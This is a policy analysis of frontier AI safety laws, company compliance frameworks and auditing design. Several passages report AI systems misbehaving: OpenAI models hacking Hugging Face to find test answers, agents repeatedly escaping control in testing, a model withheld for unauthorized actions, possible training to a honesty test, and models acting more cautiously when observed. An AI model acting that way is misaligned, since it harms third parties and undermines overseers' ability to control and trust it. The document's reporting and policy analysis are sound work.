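Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025, just before SB 53 took effect. This is a compliance framework, meaning a frontier safety framework that a developer publishes to satisfy a law. It covers cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, sabotage by AI and loss of control, sorts models' capabilities into tiers, and describes how Anthropic protects model weights and responds to incidents. Anthropic kept its older Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary statement of what it thinks best practice should be, even where this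 differs from the law. Anthropic welcomed SB 53 partly because the law would stop developers from quietly abandoning their safety practices as competition grew.

Two months later, Anthropic gave up a central part of the voluntary policy. The original 2023 version consisted of if-then commitments. If a model reached a certain capability, such as being able to help someone make a biological weapon, Anthropic would introduce stricter safeguards. It had also promised to pause development if it couldn't meet the required standard, according to Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, an article from the Midas Project, a watchdog group critical of AI companies.

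Version 3, which Anthropic (2026) announced in February, dropped the promise to pause. It separates the safeguards that Anthropic plans to adopt regardless of its competitors from more ambitious ones that it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic also publishes a "roadmap" of safety goals and grades its own progress towards them, but it says these goals are not hard commitments.

Anthropic said capability levels were much harder to judge than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, which didn't show that they were dangerous but meant Anthropic could no longer argue convincingly that they were safe. Longer laboratory studies were also inconclusive, and stronger models had come out by the time the studies finished. Anthropic also said that governments had acted slowly and that a single company might be unable to put some of the strictest safeguards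 in place. It cited a report by RAND, a research institute, which found that nobody could yet protect model weights against the most capable state hackers.

None of these reasons involves SB 53, and Anthropic might well have rewritten the policy without the law. But because it had published a separate compliance framework, it never had to make the promise to pause legally enforceable. If Anthropic had used the old policy as its SB 53 framework, the state could have held it to that promise until it published a new version with a justification. Gallagher describes the compliance framework as much thinner than the voluntary policy, with risk tiers but no binding safeguards for them.

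Version 3 is stricter in some ways. Anthropic now promises to publish a risk report every three to six months that explains how a model's capabilities, the threats it might pose and the safeguards against them relate to one another. In some circumstances, outside experts with nearly full access must publicly review the report. SB 53 doesn't require outside review, although in February Anthropic's models had not yet reached the point where its policy required it.

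Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, has said that it created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", though he didn't think this had led Anthropic to make unreasonable judgements. The German banks that underestimated their borrowers' risk of default had a similar incentive, but from a legal rule rather than a promise of their own like Anthropic's. It seems that a threshold can put pressure on test results whenever crossing it is burdensome, with or without a law. Anthropic also credits the old policy with pushing it to build better filters against requests for help with chemical and biological weapons. It activated the policy's stricter safeguards in May 2025, before either law applied.

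### OpenAI's two documents

OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026. It serves as the company's official framework under SB 53 and as a public summary of the fuller one that the EU's code requires. OpenAI still calls its older Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. The two overlap, but OpenAI promises different things in them:

| | Frontier Governance Framework | Preparedness Framework |
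|---|---|---|
| Purpose | To meet legal requirements | To set out OpenAI's own approach, including practices that go beyond the law |
| Main risks | Cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; loss of control | Cyberattacks; biological and chemical weapons; AI that improves itself |
| Models covered | Models above the legal computing thresholds, mainly once OpenAI has released them | No computing threshold; some promises apply during development |
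| If a model can attack well-defended targets without human help | The model is in Tier 3, and OpenAI won't deploy it if the remaining risk is unacceptable | The model is Critical, and OpenAI will halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards |

OpenAI's compliance framework covers more subjects. Its four categories are the ones the EU's code makes compulsory, so OpenAI very probably included harmful manipulation because of the law. But it has no tiers for manipulation and describes its approach to the subject as exploratory. It has three tiers for loss of control, although most of that scheme is exploratory too.

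Only the voluntary Preparedness Framework contains a promise to halt development when a model is at its most dangerous. Its definition of Critical cyber capability is almost identical to the compliance framework's definition of Tier 3. The compliance framework also leaves OpenAI a lot of freedom. Under it, OpenAI estimates risks with tiers "where appropriate and practicable" and "may" consult outside experts. A lawyer for the state could argue that OpenAI describes its practices as the contents of both documents together. If a court agreed, the promise to halt development might be enforceable after all.

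### Google and xAI

Gallagher has complaints about two other developers, including Google. In February 2026 Google updated Deep Think, a mode of its Gemini 3 model for hard reasoning problems. The new version scored 84.6% on a reasoning test, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. In its framework, Google promises new risk evaluations when an update brings "a material increase in performance". A spokesperson first said that the older model's evaluations still applied, and later said that Google had done additional ones and that these confirmed the update was safe to launch. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own documentation. Gallagher suspects that the updated Deep Think had been running on this new model all along.

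If Google did the additional evaluations before the launch, it kept its promise to evaluate, and the complaint is about publication. Publication could still matter because SB 53 requires transparency reports by the time of release.

xAI's framework of August 2025 contained an unusually precise rule. The company would not deploy a model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. One week later it released a coding model that had scored 71.9%, and argued that the limit didn't apply to a model designed for coding. A later model scored 49%. This could be a real improvement in honesty, or xAI could have trained the model with the test in mind. The coding model came out before SB 53 took effect, so it can't show how companies behave under the law. But outsiders could see the problem immediately because the rule contained a number, whereas complaints about vaguer promises have led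 to long arguments about wording.

### Were GPT-5.3-Codex's safeguards compulsory?

OpenAI released a coding model called GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026. It announced in the accompanying safety report, *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), that it would treat the model as High for cyber capability, a rating no earlier OpenAI model had received. OpenAI wasn't certain that the model deserved the rating, but couldn't rule it out because the model had met the thresholds on all three sets of cyber tests.

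Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a High rating triggers several safeguards, some of which are meant to catch a model that deceives its developer or hides its abilities during heavy in-house use. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reports that the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without these safeguards. OpenAI had not yet published its separate compliance framework, and the Midas Project treated the Preparedness Framework as legally binding.

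OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. In the system card, it had already called its own wording "ambiguous" and acknowledged that it could seem to require the safeguards for any model with a High cyber rating. It said it had meant to require them only when a model also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. Its tests and its experts' judgement had not shown that GPT-5.3-Codex had this ability.

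Several facts in the same system card weaken this defence. OpenAI admitted it had no robust test for long-range autonomy and relied on substitutes. It also wrote that its in-house monitoring, which reviews a model's actions afterwards, would not be adequate if the framework did require safeguards against these risks. Government testers had also seen the model keep making progress on difficult cyber tasks over tens of hours. Human experts directed that work, so it doesn't prove the model could have done it alone, but it makes a confident denial harder to accept.

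Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the AI safety advocacy group Encode, said the text didn't look ambiguous to him. OpenAI may be telling the truth about what it meant, but it explained this only when it released the model, so outsiders can't easily tell whether it was clarifying a promise or changing one that had become inconvenient. California's attorney general would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

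OpenAI itself had published the rating, the limits of its monitoring and the note about ambiguity, and without them there would have been little to argue about. It had published system cards for years before SB 53, so the law only partly explains this openness. But the law turned a disagreement about company policy into one about a possible offence, which probably drew more attention to the Midas Project's complaint.

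### The missing risk tiers

In September the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking the law at least three more times (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). By then OpenAI had its compliance framework, which had three tiers for most risks. The Midas Project said OpenAI had not assigned tiers to any of its three major releases since May: a preview of GPT-5.6, GPT-5.6 itself and GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI again said it was confident in its compliance, and that the framework explains how its existing practices align with the law.

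In the compliance framework, OpenAI promises to document the results of its risk assessments in a report on each model, and to publish details in system cards or elsewhere when a model launches. But its promise to use the tiers applies only "where appropriate and practicable", and it doesn't expressly promise to publish the tiers.

The missing tier matters little for cyber capability, because OpenAI rated Astra as Critical under the Preparedness Framework, and the definition of Critical corresponds to Tier 3. The omission is more serious for loss of control, because the Preparedness Framework has no such category.

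OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) devotes about 50 pages to whether the model obeys restrictions, deceives users or evades monitoring, and it includes tests by Britain's AI Security Institute and the safety lab Apollo Research. So the Midas Project's complaint is more about the missing conclusion than about too little testing. Without a tier, outsiders can't easily tell how much risk OpenAI thought the results showed, or check whether its safeguards were proportionate.

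The phrase "where appropriate and practicable" is OpenAI's best defence against the charge that it broke its own framework. It helps less with another SB 53 duty, which requires large developers to summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk when they release a model. The law names loss of control as one of these risks. If the state sued and a court counted each release as one violation, the maximum penalty would be $3 million, a small sum for OpenAI.

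### An intrusion that SB 53 didn't cover

The most serious known failure came between the two disputes. In July 2026, two OpenAI models, one still unreleased, hacked Hugging Face while looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test they were taking.

Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has already crossed its own red lines*, reports that several safety experts thought the models had shown Critical cyber capability. If so, OpenAI's promise to halt development applied to them. OpenAI didn't answer the magazine's questions about this and said it would publish a technical report after a review. Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, thought the models met the definition of Critical on a plain reading, but accepted there was room for dispute. The definition mentions flaws "of all severity levels", and the flaws the models exploited may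 not have been severe enough.

The intrusion also revived the dispute about GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had said in February that the extra safeguards depended on long-range autonomy, and the models that attacked Hugging Face had reportedly worked by themselves for days. This doesn't prove that OpenAI was wrong about GPT-5.3-Codex, which is a different model, but OpenAI could hardly use the same argument to explain missing safeguards for the models in the attack.

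According to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026), California's government said the intrusion didn't meet SB 53's threshold for reporting an incident. The public learned of it because OpenAI disclosed it anyway. Scott Wiener, the state senator behind the law, thought it had been a mistake to replace his broader bill, SB 1047, with a narrower one.

California used other laws against OpenAI. Its attorney general announced a formal investigation in August and subpoenaed the company in late September (California Department of Justice, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). The state sued on 16 November, according to ABC News' *California sues OpenAI, alleging AI development lacked adequate safeguards* (2026).

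The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled the public by claiming that it tested its models in secure environments under constant oversight. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it, days later. According to the complaint, OpenAI has admitted losing control of its AI agents more than 80 times during testing but has refused to give investigators detailed information about all the incidents it knows of. No court has yet ruled on these allegations.

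The complaint's title page cites California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws but not SB 53. SB 53 could still come into the case, because the unfair competition law lets the state sue over breaches of other statutes. But if the state wins by showing that OpenAI's public assurances were misleading, the unfair competition law, an old consumer protection statute, will have done more to enforce voluntary safety promises than SB 53, which was written for frontier AI.

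### A cancelled release and a call for stricter rules

OpenAI cancelled the release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, two months after it disclosed the intrusion. The company said the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorization" (Parks, 2026, *OpenAI scraps release of new 'Astra' model over safety concerns*), meaning it was too likely to take unauthorised actions. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

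OpenAI's cancellation is the best evidence so far that risk assessment can change what a developer sells. People who favour binding rules predicted that companies would sometimes delay or change a product because of a test, and OpenAI did so at a commercial cost. It is harder to show that the laws were responsible. OpenAI's compliance framework sets no pass mark for staying within authorisation, so the "bar" was apparently an internal standard. The company had also just suffered an embarrassing failure of the same kind. The attorney general was already investigating it, although he served the subpoena only after OpenAI announced the cancellation.

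OpenAI also changed its position on SB 53. While the legislature was considering the bill, OpenAI (2025) wrote to Governor Newsom and asked the state to treat developers as compliant if they signed the EU's code or a safety agreement with a federal agency. A year later, after the intrusion, it asked California to make the law stricter. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the company wanted developers to have to monitor models for serious incidents during training and testing, and to meet stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout development.

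These rules would cover the period in which OpenAI's own failure occurred. They would also require its rivals to take precautions that OpenAI was already taking, at what it called "great cost and delays to frontier research". Darren Kimura, the head of an AI software company, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the extra costs could protect OpenAI from smaller competitors, though he accepted that the rules might be necessary anyway. Small companies would face most of those costs only if the legislature also lowered SB 53's revenue threshold.

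In its private "technical compliance dialogues," the European Commission may also have persuaded companies to run better tests or add safeguards, but outsiders can't tell because neither side publishes what changed as a result.

### How much of this did the laws cause?

The laws clearly caused developers to write new documents. Anthropic and OpenAI both say they wrote their compliance frameworks to meet legal requirements, and both documents appeared after California passed SB 53. There is also fairly strong evidence that the EU's code led OpenAI to add risks to its list. Meta could provide a further check, because it has to obey SB 53 but refused to sign the code. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk doesn't include manipulation, so if Meta's compliance framework also left manipulation out, that would support the view that the code led OpenAI to list it.

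Competition is a better explanation for Anthropic's decision to drop its promise to pause. Gallagher quotes its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, telling *TIME* that the company couldn't make commitments on its own while competitors were "blazing ahead". The laws didn't solve this problem, because they don't require any of Anthropic's competitors to pause.

Companies added many of the new safeguards because their models improved. In February OpenAI had only just rated a model High for cyber capability for the first time, and by September it had rated another Critical. Its Preparedness Framework would have called for more safeguards at each step even without the laws. The intrusion at Hugging Face then gave OpenAI a strong reason to spend more on monitoring and security, regardless of the law.

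The two pairs of documents don't show that laws make companies promise less, because there is no way to know what either company would have promised without the laws. Both companies put some of their more demanding promises in the voluntary document, as the theory of symbolic compliance predicts. But Anthropic also weakened its voluntary policy, and OpenAI left its promise to halt development in a public document that anyone can quote against it. The companies may have found it natural to keep the legal document short and put new ideas where they could easily revise them.

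Researchers could learn more by rescoring the frameworks on the 65 criteria that Stelling and colleagues used. They would have to score each company's compliance framework and voluntary policy separately, since a rise in the combined score might come entirely from promises that no regulator can enforce. They could also repeat the White House study's three questions about model weights, because SB 53 now requires large developers to describe how they protect unreleased weights. Most of the companies that scored zero don't develop frontier models, so the law probably wouldn't affect them. If Meta's score rose and theirs didn't, the law would be a plausible explanation.

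Even then, the scores would cover only what companies publish. Nobody has a reliable count of incidents from before the laws, so this seemingly more direct measure of safety can't show what has changed. The figure of more than 80 losses of control at OpenAI could mean that its models had become harder to contain, that it was running many more tests, or that it had only just started looking for such incidents.

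## Which rules keep a binding method useful?

Anthropic and OpenAI both left some of their most demanding promises out of the documents they wrote to comply with the law. Any company has a reason to do this if a state can fine it for breaking rules it wrote for itself. A short calculation shows how strong that reason can be and what a legislature could do about it.

### Bigger fines, weaker promises

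Suppose a developer is deciding whether to promise, in its legally binding framework, to run a particular cyber test before every release. The promise has some value to the developer because customers, officials and potential employees trust companies that commit themselves to something testable. Call this benefit b. But a team in a hurry might miss a test. On average, the promise then costs the developer the chance of missing the test (m), times the chance of getting caught (c), times the penalty (F). It is worth making only if

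b > m × c × F

The figures below are invented, except for Illinois's maximum penalties of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for a later one.

| | Penalty of $1 million | Penalty of $3 million |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit of making the promise | $200,000 | $200,000 |
| Chance of missing the test | 20% | 20% |
| Chance of getting caught | 50% | 50% |
| Average cost of the promise | $100,000 | $300,000 |
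| Is the promise worth making? | Yes | No |

At the higher penalty, the developer does better by promising to test "where appropriate". Better detection can have the same effect. With a penalty of $1 million, an auditor who caught every missed test would raise the average cost to $200,000 and cancel out the benefit.

The developer could also become more reliable. Suppose spending $150,000 on extra staff would cut the chance of missing the test from 20% to 5%. At the higher penalty, the promise would then cost $225,000 ($150,000 for staff and $75,000 in expected penalties), which is still more than it is worth.

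If the law itself requires the test, the developer can't escape the penalty by promising less. With a $1 million penalty, the extra staff would save only $75,000 in expected penalties, and the developer wouldn't hire them. With a $3 million penalty, they would save $225,000, and the developer would hire them. The same increase that made the developer drop its own promise would make it more careful about a test required by law.

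Companies care about more than fines. A large customer might insist on a precise promise, which raises b, and the bad publicity from breaking one adds to the penalty. But the calculation suggests that if companies face heavy penalties for breaking rules they wrote themselves, the law should set minimum content for those rules, much as the output floor limits what banks can gain from their own models.

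California may move in this direction. In November 2026, the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) announced recommendations that the state, not companies, set baseline standards for all AI developers. These are not yet law. Johnson's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026) reports that Newsom presented them as a blueprint for legislation.

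When the law sets a minimum, companies may do exactly that much and stop. SB 813, a California law on AI auditing that Newsom signed in September, originally addressed this with two tiers of standards. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), which analyzes the July version of the bill, the lower tier covered what state law required and the upper tier was for systems that substantially exceeded it. An upper-tier certificate would give companies a reason to promise more if customers noticed it.

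### Which edition does the law mean?

Legislators who want to set minimum content will probably borrow it from an existing document, and such documents get revised. If the law names one edition, companies know what they have to do and legislators know what they have enacted, but that edition becomes outdated. American offshore operators had to follow an old edition of their industry's standard for years after a new one came out, and AI tests go out of date much faster. Once every new model can pass a cyber test, the result no longer helps anyone decide which models need stronger safeguards.

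A law can instead name "the current version", as Texas did with NIST's profile for generative AI. This keeps the law up to date but lets whoever edits the document change the law. The editor may be a private committee whose members work for the companies affected, and voters can't remove them. A company could also break the law because of a revision no legislator had read. Partly for such reasons, US federal agencies can incorporate only a specific edition of an outside document into their rules, and must act again to adopt a later one.

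Standards that change over time can raise concerns even when a public body writes them. The California Chamber of Commerce complained that SB 813's proposed standards commission might produce "de facto regulatory benchmarks" without the consultation and judicial review that apply to ordinary regulations. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis suggested putting the standards through the normal rulemaking process. That would address the complaint but also make the standards slower to change.

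A reasonable compromise is for the law to name an edition of the method and give a regulator perhaps six months to accept or reject each new edition after public comment. Even six months may be too long for cyber tests, so the law could fix the duty to test and the method for setting the pass mark, and let the regulator replace the test questions whenever they become too easy.

### Process, threshold or result

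A law can require developers to follow a process, such as assessing cyber risk before release. This is often the only option for dangers that nobody can measure well, such as loss of control. But a developer can go through the whole process and learn very little, as many meat plants did with their incomplete hazard analyses.

A threshold is more definite because it specifies when a company must add safeguards. But as the Frontier Model Forum describes companies' frameworks, the developer still decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, a judgment that depends partly on how people will use the model. A threshold also gives companies a reason to prefer tests that put the model just below it.

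The law could also set a limit on the result, for instance by requiring that hired attackers get past a model's safeguards in no more than one attempt in a thousand. The developer could choose its own safeguards, and an inspector could repeat the test. But the developer might then concentrate on the attacks in the test and neglect others. The scope of such a rule also matters. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* notes that New York City's 2021 law requiring audits of AI hiring tools appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much.

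Frontier AI probably needs a mixture of rules. Safeguards against misuse are the best candidates for a compulsory result because testers can attack them thousands of times. If a legislature demanded a numerical result for loss of control today, most of the numbers it received would be invented.

### Safe harbours that plaintiffs can challenge

Suppose an approved auditor certifies a developer's cyber testing of a model, criminals then use the model to attack a hospital, and the hospital sues the developer. If the safe harbour is conclusive, the hospital loses its case once the developer produces the certificate. If it is rebuttable, the hospital can still try to prove that the testing was too easy or that the developer knew about a danger it didn't cover.

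Conclusive protection would attract more companies, since they would know what they were getting for the audit. Insurers would also find the remaining risk easier to price. But a certified developer would have little legal reason to act on a danger outside the standard. The minivan maker in *Flax* knew its seats could collapse, even though they met the federal standard. Under a conclusive safe harbour, the injured family would probably have had no claim.

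The July amendments to SB 813 gave companies much less, making an audit under the state's standards "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm. That is weaker than a rebuttable safe harbour because the hospital wouldn't have to overcome any presumption in the developer's favour. Some companies may feel this is too small a reward for an expensive audit. A legislature could offer them a presumption of care, but let plaintiffs defeat it by showing that the company knew of the danger or ignored obvious signs of it.

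The protection should also expire. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) recommends that audit findings state the conditions under which they hold and lapse automatically when those conditions change. A certificate for a model that could write simple exploits shouldn't protect the developer after further training has made the model much better at writing exploits.

### Changing a framework after publication

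SB 53 lets a developer change its framework and publish the new version up to 30 days later. A stricter law could keep the old version in force until the new one had been public for 30 days. That would make clear which version applied and prevent a developer from dropping a cyber test just before a model was due to undergo it.

The drawback is that some changes are urgent. A developer might discover that a test gives wrong answers, or that a safeguard stops hospitals from finding flaws in their own software. Developers may also hesitate to make ambitious promises if they can't easily withdraw them. These problems would be smaller if the delay applied only to changes that weaken the framework, and if the regulator could approve exceptions in emergencies.

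Someone would still have to decide which changes weaken a framework. Anthropic's 2026 revision, for example, dropped the promise to pause but added outside review of some risk reports. Requiring developers to list every commitment they removed would save readers from comparing two long documents line by line.

The law also needs a rule for how developers reinterpret their own policies. OpenAI disclosed its narrow reading of its safeguards policy in the report released with GPT-5.3-Codex. The law could require a developer to publish any such reading before testing the model it would affect, so that the developer can't choose the reading after seeing the results.

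### What should an auditor check?

Penalties and minimum standards have little effect if nobody finds out what developers are doing. In September 2026, the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* directed officials to consider placing independent verifiers inside frontier developers' offices and having outsiders verify the documents developers file. The November recommendations called for independent checks throughout training, development and deployment. California will also have a registry of AI auditors, and only those on it will be able to offer or conduct AI audits, according to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits of frontier AI*.

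Auditors in Illinois will check mainly whether developers have complied with the law and their own frameworks. Under a draft federal bill, the Great American AI Act, licensed auditors would examine each large developer twice a year and also assess whether its framework and safeguards were adequate, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. This would catch a developer that followed its own framework when that framework was too weak.

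But it would also give private auditors a lot of influence over how much risk the public must accept. The Federation of American Scientists criticised federal cyber testing arrangements for letting the same agency set the standard and apply it, and the objection applies to auditors too. It would be better for a public body to define "adequate" and for auditors to choose the tests. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be able to define their own measures because only confirming the company's chosen tests could miss the main problem.

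### Who chooses and pays the auditor?

PIP chose and paid the certifier that failed to notice its fraud, and defence contractors choose and pay their CMMC assessors. The best evidence that this arrangement matters comes from an experiment on pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, published in 2013 by the economist Esther Duflo and three colleagues. For a randomly selected group of factories, they assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool, and had other people repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely than auditors under the old system to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories polluted less.

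The changes were made together, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the effect was due to the payment system. Measuring smoke from a chimney a second time is also easier than reassessing whether a model might escape its developer's control. Still, random assignment and central payment would be cheap to copy when there are only a few companies to audit.

Several proposals for AI would make auditors somewhat less dependent on the companies they assess. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* suggests that frontier companies pay into a common fund, which the Frontier Model Forum would help to start. An auditor would then not depend on a single client, but the Forum is the companies' own industry group, so auditors might still worry about offending the industry. A compulsory levy controlled by a regulator would be more independent. Anthropic has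 proposed either pooled or government funding.

The Federation of American Scientists prefers federally funded research centres because their contracts restrict outside work, so they don't rely on developers' money. But the centres depend on government agencies, some of which want to use the models themselves.

Brundage and colleagues would also standardise the terms of audits, to stop companies from shopping for lenient auditors, and require a waiting period before people move between developers and audit firms. They propose an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects the firms that audit American listed companies. Congress created that board in 2002 after Arthur Andersen had approved Enron's misleading accounts. Andersen had a valuable reputation to protect, and the scandal destroyed the firm, so an auditor's concern for its reputation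 is evidently not enough to keep it strict.

### What can the auditor see?

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed in September 2026 that outside evaluators work inside frontier companies. At Anthropic, they would have about as much access as the company's own risk teams and could publish their findings. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that some experienced auditors doubted this would work. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, thinks auditors mainly need access to people, since a million documents can be as useless as none. But he warns that auditors who share an office and Friday drinks with the staff will find it hard to criticise them.

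Rotating the auditors would reduce this danger, but they would leave just as they had learned how the company works. Alternatively, one team could work on site and a different team could write the conclusions.

Redactions are also contentious. Anthropic would keep the right to remove sensitive security details, legally privileged material and proprietary information, but not findings that were merely unfavourable. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law, expects decisions about redactions to be political and commercial anyway. Some secrecy is necessary, because a detailed account of how a model breaks into hospital computer systems would help criminals. The regulator could receive the full report and decide whether each redaction in the public version was justified.

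Brundage and colleagues divide audits into four levels of assurance. They recommend level 1, the best of current practice, for frontier AI in general, and level 2 for the leading companies soon. At level 2, auditors see more confidential information and take fewer of the company's statements on trust. They could rule out serious deception by the company only at level 4, and audits at levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible. Any audit that a law required now could therefore miss the kind of fraud PIP committed. Several of the paper's authors work for organisations that test AI models and could gain business from compulsory audits, but they openly acknowledge that audits have this limit.

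Even full access to a model may not be enough for an audit. In August the non-profit lab Transluce reported that frontier models behave differently depending on who appears to be using them. The effects were small on average, but answers tended to be more cautious when the user seemed to work for an AI company. An auditor working at the developer's office might therefore get more cautious answers than a criminal would. Chiodo recommends sampling the model's behaviour when it can't detect an observer. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, objects that samples of ordinary use don't reveal new problems before they happen. Auditors will probably need both samples and tests.

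### Are there enough auditors?

In a letter opposing the registry bill, the California Chamber of Commerce and other business groups called the AI auditing field "virtually non-existent". They had an interest in saying so, but researchers also worry about the shortage of auditors. More than 200 AI researchers and evaluators signed a letter in September calling for standards for independent evaluators (Johnson, 2026, *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*). Chiodo says an audit team needs a counterpart for every role on the development team.

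Finding enough auditors should be easier than under CMMC, because tens of thousands of contractors need CMMC certificates and only a handful of companies build frontier models. Brundage and colleagues also suggest that small audit organisations combine their expertise. But many of the people who understand these models best have worked for the companies that make them, so a long waiting period before they can audit would exclude some of the most capable auditors. A legislature might do better to bar people from auditing their own former employer for several years but let them audit its rivals sooner. California officials have until May 2027 to publish criteria for audit organisations, and they will have to decide how much independence to trade for expertise.

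### Should young methods stay voluntary for longer?

The best reason to wait before making a method binding is that the measurements are still poor. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* points out that it is notoriously hard to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to know, and that experts disagree about the main risks. Britain's AI Security Institute has described the science as "too nascent" for outside evaluations to certify a system as safe. If a law makes a bad test compulsory, companies will focus on passing it, and a pass may give false reassurance.

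Bad rules can also last. OSHA adopted thousands of voluntary standards in 1971 and took seven years to remove hundreds of trivial provisions. In the Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify*, Singer and colleagues warn that California's first decisions about how to apply SB 53, such as how detailed frameworks must be, will affect for years how the state manages AI risks. While a method is voluntary, the people who wrote it can correct mistakes without a vote in the legislature, and different companies can try different versions.

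An audit also costs small firms a larger share of their revenue. Illinois avoids most of this problem by requiring audits only of frontier developers with revenue above $500 million. California's recommended standards for all AI developers would bring the problem back, unless the duties grew with company size or model capability.

Waiting to make assessment binding doesn't necessarily produce better measurements. While assessment is voluntary, companies choose what to test and what to publish, so researchers may know little more in five years than they do now. Nobody has a reliable count of how often models escaped their developers' control before the recent laws. Waiting also leaves no binding minimum for companies' promises, and competition gives them reasons to weaken those promises. Offshore oil companies were still defending voluntary programmes the year before Deepwater Horizon exploded.

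Anthropic's position has changed. In 2024 it argued that nobody yet knew which standards to apply and that building prototypes was the way to find out. By June 2026 Amodei wanted compulsory testing by qualified outsiders, and he wanted the government to have the power to block unsafe releases. A leading developer can afford to comply with such rules more easily than a new competitor can, so his support isn't neutral evidence. But the intrusions revealed that summer made it harder to argue that the dangers were too speculative to regulate.

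A legislature can make a method binding in stages. It could require incident reports, publication of test results and access for auditors now, and leave pass marks until the tests are better. Until then, companies would still decide for themselves whether a model was safe enough to release. The law should therefore set a date for deciding on pass marks, because companies that prefer to set their own will always have a reason to argue that the science isn't ready.
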